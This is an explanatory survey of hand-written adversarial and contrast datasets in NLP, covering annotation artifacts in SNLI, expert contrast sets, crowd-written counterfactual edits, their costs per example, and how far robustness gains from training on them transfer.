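# Human-written adversarial and contrast datasets in NLP: what they cost and how far their robustness gains transfer

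## Why people write test and training examples by hand

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds programs to read and write text. Researchers have long measured progress with benchmark datasets, which are collections of texts with correct answers. Since about 2019 they have also paid people to write or edit examples that expose what a program gets wrong. Some serve as tests, some as training material, and many as both. These examples are slow and expensive to make. A model trained on them may become more reliable in general or only get better at handling one kind of trick, and the results vary a good deal between experiments.

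### Training, testing and the random split

In supervised training, researchers give a model many examples with their correct labels. The model outputs a probability for every possible label, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the correct one. To test whether the model has learned anything beyond the examples it trained on, researchers shuffle the dataset, train on the larger part and measure accuracy on the rest. Both parts then come from the same source in the same proportions, a condition statisticians call independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

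Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets helps detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not a flaw in the dataset itself. Suppose every negative film review in a dataset happens to contain the word "boring", and no positive one does. A model could learn to classify the reviews by that word alone. It would still score very well on the test, because a random split leaves the same pattern in both sets.

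*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes such patterns as systematic gaps. The dataset has no positive review containing "boring", so a rule that would fail on such a review is never tested on one. Collecting more data in the same way reproduces the gap. Rare constructions raise a related problem. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of negation, which is so infrequent that a system can ignore it with very little loss in its average score.

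### Three tasks

Most of the experiments use one of three tasks.

- **Natural language inference (NLI)** is the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors".
- **Reading comprehension** asks a question about a paragraph. Given a passage on Super Bowl history and the question "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", the model should answer "John Elway".
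- **Sentiment analysis** asks whether a text expresses a good or a bad opinion. "I love this movie!" is positive.

Researchers usually score NLI and sentiment models by accuracy. The standard dataset for reading comprehension is SQuAD, which has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of words from the paragraph. Researchers score it by exact match (EM), the percentage of questions for which the predicted answer is identical to the reference answer, or by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

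### An artifact in SNLI

The best-documented flaw of this kind is in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to build it (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). Each worker read a photograph's caption, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, split almost equally among the three labels. The quality was high by the usual measures. Four more workers labelled each of some 57,000 pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of them.

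NLI concerns the relation between two sentences, so a model given only the second, the hypothesis, should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right for 34.3% of the SNLI test set. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this with fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and two-word sequences, and it got 67.0% right. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on hypotheses alone and reached 69.0%.

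To see where the clues lay, Poliak and colleagues computed how often each word w goes with each label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

An uninformative word would appear under each of the three labels about one third of the time. "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. The captions mostly describe people doing things, so a writer could quickly contradict one by saying that the person was sleeping.

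Some of the habits probably came from the instructions, which used the caption about the two dogs and gave the sample answers "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possible) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). Gururangan and colleagues found that in the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment, and clauses of purpose like "to catch a stick" point to the neutral label. Length also helps predict the label, since half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks are neutral. They called such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning patterns left by how a dataset was written that let a model guess the label without doing the task. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the 67% depends on many small habits.

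A full model, which also receives the premise, may not rely on the shortcut. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into an Easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a Hard part, which it had labeled incorrectly. One of the strongest models of the time scored 86.5% on the whole set, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. Part of that gap may have nothing to do with the shortcut, since pairs with unusual hypotheses could be harder for anyone. The model did use the premise, since it scored 72.7% on pairs where the shortcut fails, but its overall score clearly overstated its ability.

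Other NLI datasets have the same problem as SNLI. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only model scored higher on six of them than always guessing the most common label would. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, the two datasets for which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. MultiNLI takes its premises from a wider range of writing and speech, and the hypothesis-only score on it is about 55%. Removing the easy examples afterwards works poorly because it can create new artifacts. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", for example, the word then signals that the answer is one of the other two labels.

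The datasets and the hypothesis-only test are still in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on SNLI and MultiNLI, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds its hypothesis-only baseline on ELECTRA, a much stronger pretrained network. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) notes that a test set distributed like the training data overstates the performance of a model that exploits artifacts, so the model should also be tested on data from elsewhere. A test on data collected in another way or from another source is called an out-of-distribution test.

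### Older roots

Holding a text constant and changing one detail is an old technique. Linguists use minimal pairs, two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, to show that a language treats the sounds as distinct. Gardner and colleagues trace the term to a work of 1946. Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis applied a similar idea to sentences. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Hector Levesque turned such pairs into a test for AI in 2010. A system that relies on clues unrelated to the changed word will give the same answer for both sentences, and so get one wrong. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the expert who wrote most of the collection managed about three pairs an hour.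 Language models passed 90% on the test in 2019, but in their judgement the models had not acquired common sense. In 2017, Ettinger and colleagues organised a contest called "Build It Break It, The Language Edition", in which teams of "breakers" altered sentences from film reviews so that a rival's system would get one version right and the other wrong. Each of six sentiment systems failed this way on 24% to 29% of the pairs, though the organisers found some of the breakers' labels doubtful.

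### Edits, attacks and new examples

Three kinds of examples have similar names in this literature. The table shows each one using the pair about the dogs. The first row is the seed example, which is the existing example that a person or program starts from. The other rows are illustrations.

| Product | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed example | Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
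| Label-changing edit | Two dogs are running through a house. | There are animals outdoors. | Contradiction |
| Label-preserving attack | Two dogs are running through a field. | There are anmials outdoors. | Entailment |
| New example written to fool a live model | Two dogs are running through a field. | Neither animal is standing still. | Entailment |

A label-changing edit alters an example as little as possible while making a different label correct. In the table, the hypothesis stays the same and the label flips, so a model that gets only the hypothesis as input will label both pairs the same and must get one wrong. Contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data (CAD) both consist mostly of such edits. A contrast set is a small group of edits that experts make to one test example, while CAD adds edited examples to the training set.

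A label-preserving attack tries to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) defines adversarial attacks in general this way, as modifications designed to fool machines but not humans. A program can produce millions of misspellings, but changing the correct label by rule is hard, because the rule would need to determine the correct label of the new text. Misspellings such as "anmials" usually test whether a model is too sensitive to changes that don't affect the label, while label-changing edits, such as the move from field to house, usually test whether it is not sensitive enough to changes that do.

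In adversarial data collection, writers try to fool a running model, often with text they compose from scratch. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave workers a premise and a target label, showed them the model's probabilities for each hypothesis they submitted, and let them try again until the model erred or they ran out of tries. A model that has learned from SNLI to link negation with contradiction might wrongly label "Neither animal is standing still" a contradiction. What writers find depends on the model they are trying to fool, so Gardner and colleagues kept models out of their own editing.

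### Four distances of transfer

When researchers train a model on handmade examples and report that it has become more robust, the claim can mean four things. The model may do better on:

1. new examples made the same way;
2. other adversarial sets;
3. ordinary datasets of the same task;
4. other tasks.

A gain on test sets at one distance from the new training examples does not imply a gain on more distant ones, because the new examples have their own regularities, which a model can learn instead of the task. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) demonstrates this clearly with a program-generated attack. The program added a sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about a 38-year-old quarterback, it was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl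 XXXIV." With these sentences, corrected by people, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

Jia and Liang then retrained one of the models, BiDAF, on the original data plus uncorrected sentences from the same generator. Its F1 under the same attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. Next they changed the attack slightly, putting the sentence at the start of the paragraph and using a different list of false answers. On this version the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for a model without the extra training, so nearly all the gain had disappeared. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the retrained model scored 75.1, compared with 75.8 without the extra training.

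Sometimes the loss on ordinary data is larger. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models trained on a standard dataset and continued the training on a few examples from a challenge set, again generated by program. The results differed sharply from set to set:

- One set appended the empty phrase "and true is true" to hypotheses. A hundred examples closed over 90% of the gap between ordinary and challenge scores for one NLI model, at no cost to its ordinary score.
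- Misspelled examples hardly helped, even on other misspelled examples.
- On a set about numerical reasoning, a hundred examples closed the whole gap for the same model, but its ordinary score dropped substantially.

The numerical set had an artifact. "More than" or "less than" appeared in 35% of its hypotheses, and 95% of those were neutral, so three simple rules were enough to exceed 80% accuracy. The model had very likely learned the rules rather than arithmetic.

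People write more varied text than templates produce, which is a reason to expect gains from their examples to transfer further, but their writing also has repeated patterns, as SNLI shows. Distance 3 covers two checks, one mainly for losses on the dataset the model was first trained on and one for gains on out-of-distribution data. Distance 4 is the most demanding, because a model that has learned to compare a premise with a hypothesis may not have become any better at finding an answer in a paragraph.

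### What an example costs

Writing time is only the most visible part of the price. In adversarial collection many attempts fail because the model answers correctly. Other people must then check the label, which matters most for examples that a model got wrong, since a wrong label looks exactly like a model error. Some examples fail the check and drop out, and their cost falls on those that remain. A rough formula for the cost of one kept example, meaning one that passed checking and entered the final dataset, is:

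cost per kept example = (attempts × pay per attempt + checkers × pay per check) / share kept

Suppose, using invented figures, that each example takes three attempts at 20 cents each and two checkers at 10 cents each, and that 80% of examples are kept. Each kept example then costs one dollar, five times the price of a single unchecked attempt. Bonuses add to that cost, and Nie and colleagues paid one for every example that fooled the model and passed verification. They also put attempts that had not fooled the model into the training set, so an attempt that is useless for a test may still be useful for training.

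Checking the examples takes effort too. Bowman and colleagues caught some of their checkers guessing at random, deleted that work and restricted the job to about 30 trusted people. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had three workers vote on each edited NLI pair, settled the split votes themselves, and discarded about 9% of the data.

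Crowd workers who write examples earn cents per item, while researchers who edit their own test sets usually report their hours but no wage, which makes expert work look cheaper than it is. Papers also report different units. Gardner and colleagues give minutes per edit, Kaushik and colleagues give dollars, and Nie and colleagues give seconds per verified error, which is an example that the model got wrong and whose label other people confirmed.

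## Contrast sets: experts edit ten test sets

Gardner and colleagues, 26 researchers in total, repaired existing test sets instead of building new ones. They edited test examples from ten published datasets by hand, usually in ways that changed the correct answer. The work took roughly 300 hours, based on the figures in their appendix.

### The neighbourhood of one example

A classifier in effect divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and a gap in the test data can hide a misplaced border. Nobody can fill every gap, so Gardner and colleagues check the borders closely in a few places. They define the local decision boundary around a test example x as

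{(x', y') : d(x, x') < ε}

where x' is another input, y' is the correct answer to it, d is a measure of distance between inputs, and ε sets how near x' must be. Despite its name, this "boundary" is a set of labelled neighbours and not a line, since text has no continuous space in which to draw one. A contrast set is any sample from it, normally one in which y' differs from the correct answer to x.

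In practice nobody computes the distance d. The group left both it and the choice of neighbours to expert judgement. An edit should be small enough to preserve any artifact that the seed example contains.

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, including the seed. The table shows a hypothetical sentiment model's results on four sets, each with one seed and one edit.

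| Seed example | Correct / model | Edit | Correct / model | Whole set right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I laughed all the way through. | positive / positive | I yawned all the way through. | negative / negative | Yes |
| A boring plot, badly acted. | negative / negative | A clever plot, well acted. | positive / positive | Yes |
| I hoped it would end soon. | negative / negative | I hoped it would never end. | positive / negative | No |
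| The ending could not have been better. | positive / positive | The ending could have been better. | negative / positive | No |

The model scores 100% on the seeds, 50% on the edits and 75% overall. Its consistency is 2/4, or 50%.

Consistency also depends on set size. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets 81% of pairs fully right but only 53% of sets of six. The ten datasets average between one and five edits per set, so their consistency scores are not directly comparable.

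### Editing questions, photographs and parse trees

DROP is a reading comprehension dataset whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph about a football game, a census or a war. Crowd workers wrote the questions, and a baseline model filtered out those it could already answer, but easy patterns remained. The most frequent answer to "How many...?" is 2, questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the paragraph, and many questions need only one step of reasoning.

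The editors made three kinds of change. They added reasoning steps, modeled on the football questions, which often had several. They reversed part of a question's meaning, changing "shortest" to "longest" or asking for the names of countries instead of a count. They also changed the order of events by rearranging the question or the paragraph or by swapping the dates.

NLVR2 tests whether a model can judge if a sentence about two photographs is true. In one seed example, the sentence correctly describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one image. Changing the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes the sentence false. The editors also replaced photographs with others from web searches. For example, if the left photograph shows two dogs and the right shows one, a sentence stating that there are more dogs on the left is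 true. Replacing the right photograph with one that shows two dogs makes the sentence false.

In dependency parsing, a program links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to "ate", while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". The editor searched collections of hand-parsed English for sentences with this kind of ambiguity and changed the noun phrase after the preposition. For example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency", which moves the link from "talks" to "demanded". Half of the 150 edits moved the link from a noun to a verb, and half moved it from a verb to a noun.

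### Why the authors, and why no model

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who made a dataset also write its contrast sets, because they know which abilities they meant to test and that knowledge is hard to pass on to crowd workers. Writing the contrast sets also takes little effort compared with building the dataset. For sentiment, the group edited the same film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had paid crowd workers to edit, so the experts' edits can be compared with the crowd workers'.

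The experts kept models out of the editing so that the sets wouldn't be tied to one model's weaknesses. They do allow trying a model on a handful of early edits to learn which phenomena are worth the time, as long as this stays separate from the real editing. Humanity's Last Exam, a later expert-written test, by contrast kept questions because models failed them.

The group would also have preferred to write the contrast sets before anyone had published results on the datasets. Once a test set is widely used, researchers have already drawn conclusions from it, and knowledge of existing models may influence the editing. The group wrote all ten of its sets after results had been published, so this knowledge may have influenced them too.

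### The price of an edit

For most of the datasets, Gardner and colleagues report an average of 1 to 3 minutes per example, or about 17 to 50 hours per 1,000. The table adds details from their appendix. For seven datasets, the time per example is the total hours divided by the number of edited examples, so it includes checking. Scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Task | Edits | Minutes per edit | Original test | Edits only | Consistency |
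|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Sentence about two photographs | 994 | 0.5 (text), 2 (image) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 488 | 7 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Order of events in news | 401 | 4 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Dependency parsing | 150 | 10 to 15 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | For or against a claim | 217 | 3 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
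| DROP | Arithmetic over paragraphs | 947 | 1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that turn on pronouns | 700 | 3 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause to a new situation | 974 | 4 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 339 | 3 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 646 | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Film reviews took about 7 minutes each to edit because they are long and the editor has to keep the whole text coherent. That figure includes 100 additional reviews from outside the test set. On PERSPECTRUM, checking took more total time than writing because one person spent a minute negating each claim and two others each spent a minute confirming the label.

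Parsing took the most time. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 parses would take one person 250 hours, or more than six 40-hour weeks. At 10 minutes each, they would take 167 hours. For each parse, the editor had to find a natural replacement phrase and then redo the grammatical annotation around it. Only a small fraction of sentences allowed this change, so a larger set might also run short of suitable sentences.

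The group reports no wages. At an assumed $40 an hour, a three-minute edit costs $2 and a fifteen-minute parse $10.

### What the models scored

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues trained a model at or near the state of the art on the original training set. Every model scored lower on the edited examples than on the original test set, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The largest fall was on DROP, where F1 went from 79.9 to 54.2. Consistency on DROP, the percentage of contrast sets in which every answer had an F1 above 80, was 39.0. On IMDb, the model's score fell from 93.8 to 84.2 and its consistency was 77.8. The group read the IMDb result as a sign that existing models already handled most of what those edits tested.

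Models may score lower on the edits because the edits are harder than the originals or contain more mistakes. To check, members of the group answered at least 100 original questions, and one edit of each, from four of the datasets. Nobody answered examples they had edited themselves. Human scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (compared with 9.6 for models), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and 6.8 on Quoref (15.1). Difficulty therefore explains little of the models' loss on IMDb, but it may explain a fair part of it on Quoref. The check did not cover DROP, MC-TACO or parsing, which had the three largest falls in model scores.

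The DROP results offer some indirect evidence that the edits did not lower the model's score mainly by making questions harder. The group sorted 100 edits by type and found an F1 of 67.5 on questions with added reasoning steps, 53.2 on those with reversed meaning and 47.3 on those with reordered events. If difficulty were the main cause, the added steps should have lowered the score most, but they lowered it least.

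The parser's errors are the most informative. The same design scores 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences, but here the parser got both versions of a sentence right in only 17.3% of pairs. Subtracting that figure from its accuracies on the originals and the edits shows that it got only the original right in 47.4% of pairs, only the edit right in 28.7%, and neither right in 6.6%. It was therefore right exactly once in about three quarters of the pairs, as it would be if it ignored the change. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser has a fixed preference for attaching "with" to "demanded" or to "talks", whatever follows. An ordinary test would probably miss this, because any given three-word sequence is rare and parsed sentences are expensive.

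### Consistency and accuracy

A low consistency score can reflect a fixed habit like the parser's or just a low accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, offer a way to separate the two. Suppose there are n pairs and the model gets a of the 2n answers right. If those right answers fell at random, the probability of exactly c fully correct pairs would be

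P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor picks the fully correct pairs, the second picks the pairs with one right answer, and the power of two covers which member of each was right. Adding up the probabilities for every value up to the model's own c gives its relative consistency, which is high when an equally accurate model would be unlikely to do better.

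In the invented example, n is 4 and a is 6. There are 28 ways to place six right answers, of which 24 give two correct pairs and 4 give three. The relative consistency is 24/28, or 86%, so the model's 50% consistency is about what we would expect by chance given its accuracy.

Johnson and Marasović applied the measure to four of the published sets. Parsing and ROPES have almost the same consistency, 17.3 and 17.6, but their relative consistencies are nearly 0% and 97.8%. The ROPES model was often wrong, but when it answered one version of a question correctly, it tended to get the other right as well. MC-TACO had a consistency of only 8.0 but a relative consistency of 95.2%. The calculation assumes that all examples are equally difficult. Because they aren't, some of the high values may come from easy pairs. The parser's low value is harder to attribute to this assumption, because variation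 in difficulty between pairs would raise the figure.

### Two limits

Gardner and colleagues state two limits of the method. The first is that a contrast set can only reveal failures. An editor samples a few of an example's enormous number of neighbours, and a model that gets all of those right may still fail on others. Consistency is thus an upper bound on how well the model does around an example. Ordinary and adversarial test sets have the same limit.

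The second limit is that experts have to design new edits for each dataset. The rule for prepositions doesn't help with film reviews, and someone has to decide what each dataset was meant to test. The group considers this manageable, because a dataset's makers should have worked it out already. The purpose was less clear for BoolQ, because its questions come from real Google searches and follow no plan. Designing edits for one dataset also saves few hours on the next.

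### Training on bundles

Gardner and colleagues did not put contrast sets into the training data, because a model could learn new shortcuts from them. A year later, four members of the group tried a similar approach in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (Dua, Dasigi and colleagues, 2021). They trained models on bundles, which are small groups of nearly identical questions with different answers. For comparison questions from the dataset HotpotQA, a program made the bundles by swapping words such as "more" and "less", negating the verb or exchanging the two things under comparison. Another dataset, ROPES, already contained suitable pairs, so no one had to be paid to write bundles.

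One bundle asks which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and then which has fewer. Standard training raises the probability of the right answer to each question separately, and the model may meet the two questions far apart. Dua and colleagues added a second objective that compares them directly. In its most successful version, the model had to raise

p(Marsilea | more) / [p(Marsilea | more) + p(Marsilea | fewer)]

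If the model gives "Marsilea" a probability of 0.9 for the first question and 0.8 for the second, its answer to the first looks good, but the ratio is only 0.53. To raise the ratio, the model must use the word that differs between the questions.

They tested this on T5-large, a general-purpose language model. On the comparison questions, consistency on held-out bundles was 51.2 with standard training, 76.7 when they only added the generated questions, and 87.3 with the new objective. Most of that gain came from the extra examples. EM on unseen ordinary comparison questions rose from 70.8 to 73.9 with the added questions and to 77.1 with the new objective. The training therefore helped with new examples made the same way and with ordinary questions from the same dataset, but the experiment did not test transfer to another dataset.

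On ROPES, EM rose from 65.7 to 76.6 on the development set but only from 56.7 to 60.5 on the official test set, which differs markedly from the training questions. Quoref has no natural pairs, so the bundles came from the model's own alternative answers. F1 barely changed, from 84.8 to 85.0. Most of the alternatives were ungrammatical versions of the same answer, so there was little to contrast.

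Johnson and Marasović later tried the objective on CondaQA, a dataset in which edits change or remove a negation. For the smaller of two models, the best mixture of the two objectives raised consistency from 42.9 to 43.4 on edits that changed what was negated, and from 42.4 to 44.9 on edits that removed the negation. Using the new objective alone lowered consistency on the first kind of edit to 40.3. With a larger model, the best setting gained about three points on each kind of edit, and others gained almost nothing. Closely matched examples can clearly help training, but the benefit varies a lot between datasets. None of these experiments tested whether bundles written by experts would be worth their cost as training data.

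### Scores on later models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested Flan-T5-11B on eight of the ten sets. The model had already been trained on the training data for all eight. Consistency had risen considerably on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but on BoolQ and DROP it had not kept up with the gains in ordinary accuracy. It remained below the ordinary score on every set, and prompting the model to reason step by step did not raise it on any. Sentiment was the closest to solved. The best of 19 other models that Gupta and colleagues trained got 95.7% of the edited reviews right, compared with 84.2% for the 2020 model. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Flan-T5-11B is several generations old.

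More recent work has adapted the idea instead of rerunning the old sets. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) argue that manual editing is too slow to keep pace with new models. They automate it for NLI, but only with edits meant to leave the label unchanged. Their program replaces a word that appears in both the premise and the hypothesis, so "A yellow dog is running outdoors" might become "A teenage dog is running outdoors". Language models propose the replacements, and the program keeps only those at least as probable in context as the original word. In a final manual check of 100 variants from each of three test sets, 91% to 100% were good, and the correct label held in all of them.

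The test is deliberately easy, since the variants keep most of the artifacts of SNLI and MultiNLI. Models had little trouble with individual variants. Zgreabăn and colleagues then counted a seed as correct only if the model got a given share of its variants right. Most models matched their accuracy on the seeds only when the required share was about half or less. The two large language models they tested, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B, followed the same pattern, and their accuracy fell especially steeply at stricter thresholds. Part of the decline is arithmetic, because getting 18 of 20 variants right is harder than getting one example right. But the colour or age of the dog would not affect a model that followed the reasoning. Both language models date from 2024 and are small, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

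Other successors use harder material. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds made minimal edits to competition problems. They produced one set of problems that the original solution method still solves and another that it doesn't. The second set works like a contrast set for reasoning, because a model that has memorised a solution will go wrong on a problem that looks almost the same.

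*NumPert* (2025) tests stronger models on label-changing edits, altering the numbers in true claims to make them false. GPT-5 correctly judged 76.2% of the original claims and 89.2% of those in which a random number had replaced the correct one. On edits involving negative numbers it scored only 33.3%, compared with 47.1% for the older GPT-4o and 25.5% for o3, so leading models could still fail on label-changing edits in 2025. The higher score on random replacements is harder to interpret, because a model that tends to answer "false" will do well on edited claims and badly on true ones. Separate accuracy scores for the two groups cannot distinguish that tendency from careful checking of the numbers, but consistency can, because it requires the model to judge both the true claim and its edited version correctly.

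## Crowd workers rewrite film reviews and sentence pairs

Gardner and colleagues kept their edits out of the training data. Kaushik and colleagues had already used the same kind of edit, written by crowd workers, for both training and testing. The workers started from 2,500 IMDb film reviews and 2,500 SNLI sentence pairs.

### The causal argument

In the IMDb reviews, "horror" is associated with negative labels and "romantic" with positive ones. Both words help a model on an ordinary test, although neither expresses an opinion. Standard statistical learning gives no reason to treat "horror" differently from "awful", because both carry information about the label. Kaushik and colleagues use ideas from the study of causality to distinguish them. They call an association spurious if it comes from a common cause, so that changing the feature would not change the correct label. For example, replacing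 "horror" with "western" doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, but replacing "awful" with "excellent" does.

An editor can break a spurious association without knowing that it exists, by changing the opinion and leaving everything else alone. Suppose 100 reviews contain "horror", 80 of them negative and 20 positive. Each gets an edited twin that has the opposite label but still contains the word. In the combined data,

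p(negative | "horror") = (80 + 20) / 200 = 0.5

and the result would be the same for any starting proportions. "Awful" keeps its value as a clue, because the editor has to remove or reverse it to change the opinion. The edited reviews alone would not help, since among them "horror" now goes with positive labels.

### Three instructions

The workers had to make the text fit its new label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and adding "who are they kidding?"

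For NLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other unchanged. They did this for each of the two labels the original pair did not have, so one original pair could produce four new pairs. For example, "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral.

The two workers who revised each review mostly changed it in different places. Kaushik and colleagues compared the positions of the words each worker had replaced or inserted. On average, 25.5% of the positions changed by either worker were changed by both. This overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest.

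### About a dollar per example

The study involved 713 workers, and the final data contains edits by 518 of them. In pilot runs, a review took about 5 minutes to revise and an NLI sentence about 4. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, which works out at $7.80 an hour for reviews and $9.75 for NLI, both above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Workers who checked NLI pairs received $0.15 per check.

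The researchers read every revised review themselves over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and kept one of the two versions at random. This left 2,440 reviews. They kept an NLI seed only if all four of its edits were valid, which left 9,064 pairs. The total cost was $10,778.14, or about $0.94 for each of the 11,504 kept examples.

Repeating the work would probably cost slightly more per example than that average. At the listed rates, revising 2,500 reviews twice costs $3,250, and one revision and three checks for each kept NLI pair cost about $9,970. Together that is about $2,400 more than the reported total, so one payment may sometimes have covered several edits or checks. The listed rates give about $1.15 per kept example. Neither this figure nor the reported average includes the researchers' time. Even so, crowd work was much cheaper than expert work. At $40 an hour, the seven minutes that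 Gardner and colleagues spent on each review would cost $4.67, compared with $1.30 for two crowd revisions.

### Results on the revised reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several sentiment models on the original reviews, the revised ones, or both. The table shows accuracy for three of them. The SVM is a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, the Bi-LSTM is a small neural network trained from scratch, and BERT is a larger network first trained on a large amount of other text.

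| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
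| About 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The Bi-LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.3% on original reviews to 55.7% on revised ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. BERT lost only about five points. After training on both kinds of review, the Bi-LSTM reached 81.5% on the originals (81.7% in the paper's introduction) and 92.0% on the revisions.

More unedited data was a poor substitute for the edits. The Bi-LSTM trained on 19,000 original reviews classified only 68.0% of the revised ones correctly. Training with the edits changed accuracy on ordinary reviews only slightly. Compared with training on the same number of unedited reviews, accuracy fell by 1.4 points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT, and rose by 1.1 for the Bi-LSTM.

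Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to classify reviews from the incidental text alone. They deleted from the training reviews the words that editors had changed and trained on the rest, which could have belonged to a positive or a negative review. The Bi-LSTM still classified 60.2% of the original test reviews correctly, while BERT did no better than chance.

### Results on the revised sentence pairs

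BERT did much worse on NLI. The table gives its accuracy on the original SNLI pairs, pairs with a revised premise, and pairs with a revised hypothesis.

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

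BERT trained on 1,670 original pairs lost 32.5 points when tested on revised premises. In the two rows with 8,300 pairs, training on unedited data instead of edited data raised the score on ordinary SNLI pairs by 4.3 points, but lowered it by 20.0 on revised premises and 3.5 on revised hypotheses. The edits therefore helped mainly on revised premises. The full SNLI training set did better than the edited data on revised hypotheses, but it is about sixty times as large.

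Revised premises are so hard because they make the label suggested by the hypothesis's wording wrong, which misleads a model that relies on the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI fell from 69.0% on the original test pairs to 15.4% on those with revised premises, far below the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label. A low score on this test is good evidence that a model uses this shortcut, but it overstates how often the model would fail on ordinary text.

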